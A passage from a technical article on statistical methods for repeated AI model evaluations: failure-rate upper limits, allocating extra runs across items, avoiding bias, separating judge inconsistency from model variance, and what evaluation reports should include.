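A failure that occurs in 1% of runs has an 18% chance of appearing at least once in 20 runs, a 63% chance in 100 and a 95% chance in 300.

If none of $K$ runs fails, the same formula gives an upper limit on the failure rate $p$. The 95% limit is the $p$ at which $K runs without a failure would have a 5% chance, so $(1-p)^K = 0.05$. Since $\ln 0.05$ is about −3, the limit is about $3/K$ when $K$ is large.

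| Runs without a failure | Exact 95% upper limit | $3/K$ |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 60% |
| 20 | 14% | 15% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 0.3% |

Five clean runs are therefore compatible with a failure rate of 45%. An evaluator can set a lower limit on the average failure rate by combining runs from different items. Five clean runs on each of 80 items would give a limit of about 0.75%, though individual items could still fail far more often. The evaluator must choose the 80 items in advance, because choosing them for their clean records makes the limit meaningless.

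The runs must also be independent. Twenty repetitions with the same seed on a deterministic server count as one run. The limit applies only to the prompt and settings tested, so a different wording of the request could have a much higher failure rate.

Rare failures matter because users can try again. Larsen looked at the 454 request-model pairs in which the model complied with a harmful request at least once in 20 runs. For the median pair, an attacker would need only two attempts to get a compliant answer. Most requests with a 1% compliance rate would be missing from this group, because each has an 82% chance of getting no compliant answer in 20 runs.

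### Putting extra runs where results vary

When the goal is a precise total score on a fixed set of items, equal numbers of runs are wasteful. Let $K_i$ be the number of runs on item $i$. The variance of the score is

$$\frac{1}{N^2}\sum_i \frac{p_i(1-p_i)}{K_i}$$

One more run on item $i$ reduces this sum by about $p_i(1-p_i)/K_i^2$. In the best allocation, an extra run is worth the same on every item, because otherwise the evaluator could gain by moving one. That requires

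$$K_i \propto \sqrt{p_i(1-p_i)}$$

which statisticians call Neyman allocation. An item with a pass rate of 0.9 should get 60% as many runs as one with a pass rate of 0.5, and an item with a pass rate of 0.98 should get 28% as many.

In the invented test, 1,000 runs spread equally across the items give a standard deviation of 0.71 points. If the evaluator knew which 20 items were borderline, 50 runs on each of those would reduce it to 0.32. In practice, the evaluator needs a first pass over all the items to find the borderline ones.

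Reusing that first pass can bias the score. Suppose the evaluator runs every item five times, adds 25 runs to those with mixed results, and then averages all of each item's runs. An item with a true pass rate of 0.9 has a 59% chance of passing all five initial runs and keeping a perfect score. If it fails once or twice, the 25 new runs pull its average back towards 0.9. Because only the unlucky results are diluted, the item's expected score is 0.949 instead of 0.9.

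There are two ways to avoid this, and both require at least one new run on every item:

- Use the first pass only to decide where the new runs go, and calculate the score from the new runs alone.
- Average the first-pass and second-pass results for each item with weights fixed in advance, such as 30% and 70%, whatever the number of new runs.

Both give unbiased scores, but using only the new runs discards half the budget in this example. Suppose the evaluator spends 500 runs on the first pass, then gives every item two new runs and divides the remaining 300 among the items with mixed results. With the 30% and 70% weights, the standard deviation is about 0.54 points, which equal allocation would need about 1,700 runs to match. Using only the second pass gives a standard deviation of about 0.65 points, barely better than equal allocation.

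If the goal is instead to find rare failures, the extra runs should go to items that have not yet failed, especially those where a failure would do the most harm. Items with mixed results are already known to fail sometimes.

### Can a single run predict instability?

Fu and colleagues suggest, but have not tested, that the token probabilities from one run could predict instability. If so, evaluators could skip the first pass and instead count the steps where the top two tokens are nearly tied, then estimate how likely rounding is to flip each one. With ten such steps and a 10% risk at each, the chance that another greedy run produces different text is $1-0.9^{10}$, or 65%.

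That number describes the text, but the evaluator needs to know about the answer. The probabilities don't distinguish a harmless choice between "The" and "After" from a forking token. They also cover only the path the model took, not the choices it would have faced after a flip.

Related work on detecting errors has a similar limit. In *Learned Hallucination Detection in Black-Box LLMs using Token-level Entropy Production Rate*, Moslonka and colleagues (2025) average the entropy over all the tokens of one answer, then train a simple classifier to predict whether the answer is wrong. They tested models with 8 to 24 billion parameters, mainly on short factual questions. Predicting errors is a different task from predicting instability, because a model can be wrong on every run. They acknowledge that entropy can miss errors the model makes with confidence.

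A further obstacle is that many providers withhold token probabilities for the reasoning chain, where most of the near-ties occur. Moslonka and colleagues report that OpenAI's API returned probabilities for at most 20 candidate tokens per step, but that is enough to see a near-tie. In one model they tested, the top ten candidates usually held more than 99.99% of the probability.

One run is enough in a case Miller describes, where the answer is a single token with no reasoning before it. The probability of the correct token is then the pass rate at a temperature of 1. The evaluator can use that probability as the item's score, which removes the variation between sampled runs.

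For longer answers, a prediction from one run could still help the evaluator decide which items get extra runs. If the score is calculated with one of the unbiased methods, a poor prediction wastes some runs but doesn't distort the result.

### Is it the model or the judge?

When another model scores the answers, some of the variation between runs may come from the judge. Two items can both have a pass rate of 0.5, one because half of its answers are clearly right and half clearly wrong, and the other because every answer is ambiguous and the judge passes each one half the time. Repeating the runs doesn't distinguish these items, because each run produces both a new answer and a new judgement.

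Scoring the same saved transcripts again can. Let $q$ be the probability that the judge passes a particular transcript. The variance of the results on an item is then

$$p(1-p) = \text{Var}(q) + \overline{q(1-q)}$$

where $\text{Var}(q)$ comes from differences between the model's answers and the average of $q(1-q)$ comes from the judge. The evaluator only needs two disagreement rates to separate them. If two runs get different results 50% of the time, and two scorings of the same transcript differ 10% of the time, the judge contributes a fifth of the variance.

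Larsen's comparison of identical responses was a partial check of this kind. Across all temperatures, the judge gave different labels to 0.44% of pairs of identical responses from Llama 3.1 8B and 3.61% from Qwen 2.5 7B. The rate was about eight times as high for Qwen, so evaluators should measure the judge's inconsistency separately for each model they test. Identical responses are probably often short, standard refusals, which are easy to label. Rescoring a sample of all transcripts would include the ambiguous ones.

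Running the judge at temperature zero makes it more consistent, but it may then repeat the same mistake. To find such mistakes, evaluators need a second judge or human reviewers. Larsen's two judges agreed on 89.1% of about 35,000 responses. In the most common disagreement (1,580 cases), Llama 3.1 70B labelled the response a refusal and Claude 3.5 Haiku labelled it a partial answer. Counting only responses on which the judges agreed reduced the share of requests with mixed labels from 26.8% to 17.5%. Larsen cautions that this reduction doesn't measure judge noise, because the responses the judges disagree on may be the ones where the model's own behaviour is borderline.

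### What to report

Published results vary widely in how much of this they include. Hochlehnert and colleagues listed the AIME'24 settings for 21 open reasoning models and found that the number of runs per score ranged from 1 to 64. Wang notes that leading evaluations still often leave out the uncertainty from the choice of items. Miller reported in 2024 that Inspect, the UK AI Safety Institute's evaluation software, already calculated standard errors correctly. In August 2026, *One Symptom, Three Levers* still advised readers to check how many seeds each number was based on.

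A report on hard cases should include:

- the model version, prompt, temperature, other sampling settings and token limit, with the share of runs that reached the limit
- the number format, hardware, server software and batch size, where the evaluator knows them
- the number of items, the number of runs on each, whether every run had its own seed, and how the evaluator chose the items
- the average score with its standard error, and whether that error covers only new runs of the same items or also a new choice of items
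- the paired difference and its standard error, if the report compares models
- the number of clean runs and the upper limit on the failure rate, wherever a serious failure did not appear
- the judge's identity and settings, and how often it disagreed with itself on the same transcripts
- the number of passes for every item, with the transcripts if they are safe to publish.

The number of passes for every item is what identifies borderline items. After five runs of the invented test, a typical set of results would be:

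| Passes out of five | Items |
|---|---|
| 5 | 81 |
| 4 | 3 |
| 3 | 6 |
| 2 | 6 |
| 1 | 3 |
| 0 | 1 |

The average is 90%. The model passed 99 items at least once and 81 every time. The item with no passes is one of the 20 with a pass rate of 0.5, but only further runs would show that it isn't a stable failure. A model that always passed 90 items and always failed the other 10 would also score 90%, but it would have no items in the middle four rows.
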